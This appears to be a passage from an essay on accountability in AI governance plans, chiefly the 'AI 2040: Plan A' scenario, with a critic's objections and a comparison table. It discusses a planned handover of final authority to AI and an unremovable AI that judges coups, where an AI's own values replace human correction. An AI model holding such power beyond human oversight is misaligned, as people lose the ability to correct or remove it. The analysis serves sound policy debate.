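An AI with sound values that blocked unlawful seizures of power could protect people from a tyrant better than any existing institution does, because, unlike a general, it might be impossible to frighten or bribe. But somebody has to decide what counts as a coup. If the AI decided, its judgement could settle who governed after a disputed election, and nobody could remove it for judging badly. The problem would be worse in a dictatorship. Alexander expects each country either to give its AI the country's own values or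 to let companies and individuals choose the values. If the Chinese Communist Party chose them and the AI's role extended beyond weapons, an AI that blocked every unlawful seizure of power would also block a democratic revolution.

The plan is much easier to reverse before the handover. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that governments could extend the pause indefinitely if the safety research failed. After the handover, people would have to rely on having chosen the AI's values correctly. The plan deliberately gives up some accountability, on the view that trustworthy AI would be safer than leaving the most dangerous decisions to people.

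### Objections from a paid critic

The AI Futures Project paid a part-time consultant to criticise its drafts, then asked the consultant to publish the remaining disagreements alongside the launch. It did not review what the consultant wrote. Three of the consultant's objections concern accountability.

The first objection is that the handover happens too fast for people to consent. In the scenario, AI safety becomes a proper science in 2038, people begin to trust AI in 2039, and governments hand over control in 2040. Even if the experts were right, most people could not understand the decision in that time. The consultant adds that a coordinated handover seems to leave the choice to international regulators, although each country's citizens should decide how much influence AI has over them.

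Kokotajlo partly answered this in the interview. He said that nobody in 2037 should stick to a plan written in 2026, and that governments should pause for longer if life has become too chaotic and everyone is scared. The date is therefore flexible, but he didn't propose a referendum or any other way for the public to refuse. A vote in each country before the handover would be a fairly simple addition, though it's hard to see China's government agreeing to a free one.

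The second objection is that leaders could use a top-down deal to consolidate power at home. The consultant thinks a treaty would be sturdier if it built on domestic regulation that already worked, and expects political conflict inside each country to matter more than the race between them. Republicans and Democrats already fear what the other side could do with AI, which could make both cautious. By the end of July, Kokotajlo also thought the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. This would give Congress and the courts a role before any summit and is probably the most useful change to the plan so far.

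The consultant's third objection is that Plan A concentrates on preventing a sudden jump to world domination. The consultant instead expects the AI industry to gain power gradually, so that in ten or twenty years control of AI matters about as much in world politics as control of the American or Chinese military does now. One author denied that the team had accepted a sharp takeoff uncritically, citing a long record of fairly accurate forecasts and AI companies' revenue, which has grown faster than AI 2027 predicted.

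Both could be right, because revenue is one way an industry gradually gains power. Public research and many competitors would help at either pace. But a company that gained influence through lobbying, campaign donations and government contracts over twenty years would not need to hide anything in its training records. The plan relies on regulators and voters to resist that kind of influence, and gives them better information to do so.

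*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* notes that other critics have accused the scenario of "selective optimism" because its governments keep making wise decisions. Astral Codex Ten openly says that other countries in the scenario behave as their interests suggest, but America is "wise and foresightful by narrative fiat". That is fair in a recommendation, which has to describe what someone should do, but it isn't evidence that an American government with this much power over AI would stay accountable. The AI Futures Project asks critics to compare the plan with other existing plans instead of a pleasant fantasy, and few of those plans are as detailed. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a post about further research, invites other people to write competing scenarios.

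Kokotajlo and his colleagues estimate a 5 to 20 per cent chance that governments will adopt Plan A or something like it. If governments do adopt it, Kokotajlo still sees roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. He also told 80,000 Hours that the team does not claim power would be less concentrated than it is today, only less concentrated than under the other plans it considered.

### The answers side by side

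The table separates what each author assumes about accountability from what they argue for or build into a plan.

| Question | *AI as Normal Technology* | Buterin's reply to AI 2027 | *AI 2040: Plan A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Firms, public bodies and their regulators, with people supervising AI | Individuals, cities and countries that control their own defences | The American and Chinese governments above all; AI has the last word on some matters from 2040 |
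| Who can remove them? | No specific answer | No answer | Voters in democracies; nobody in China outside the Party; nobody once AI has the last word |
| Where does income come from? | Mostly wages, with stronger safety nets | No answer | A dividend from permits for chips and robots |
| What does it cost rulers to ignore people? | Employers still need supervisors; no answer for governments | People with their own defences are harder to coerce | Elected leaders could lose office; little cost elsewhere |
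| What could reverse a bad turn? | Slow diffusion, a free press and regulation | Having no single power in control of every defence | A longer pause or the destruction of new data centres; after 2040, mainly the AI's own values |
| Is accountability assumed, argued for or designed in? | Human control of AI is argued for; control of governments is mostly assumed | Spreading the defences is argued for; political accountability is assumed | Openness is designed in; working elections and a wise American government are assumed |
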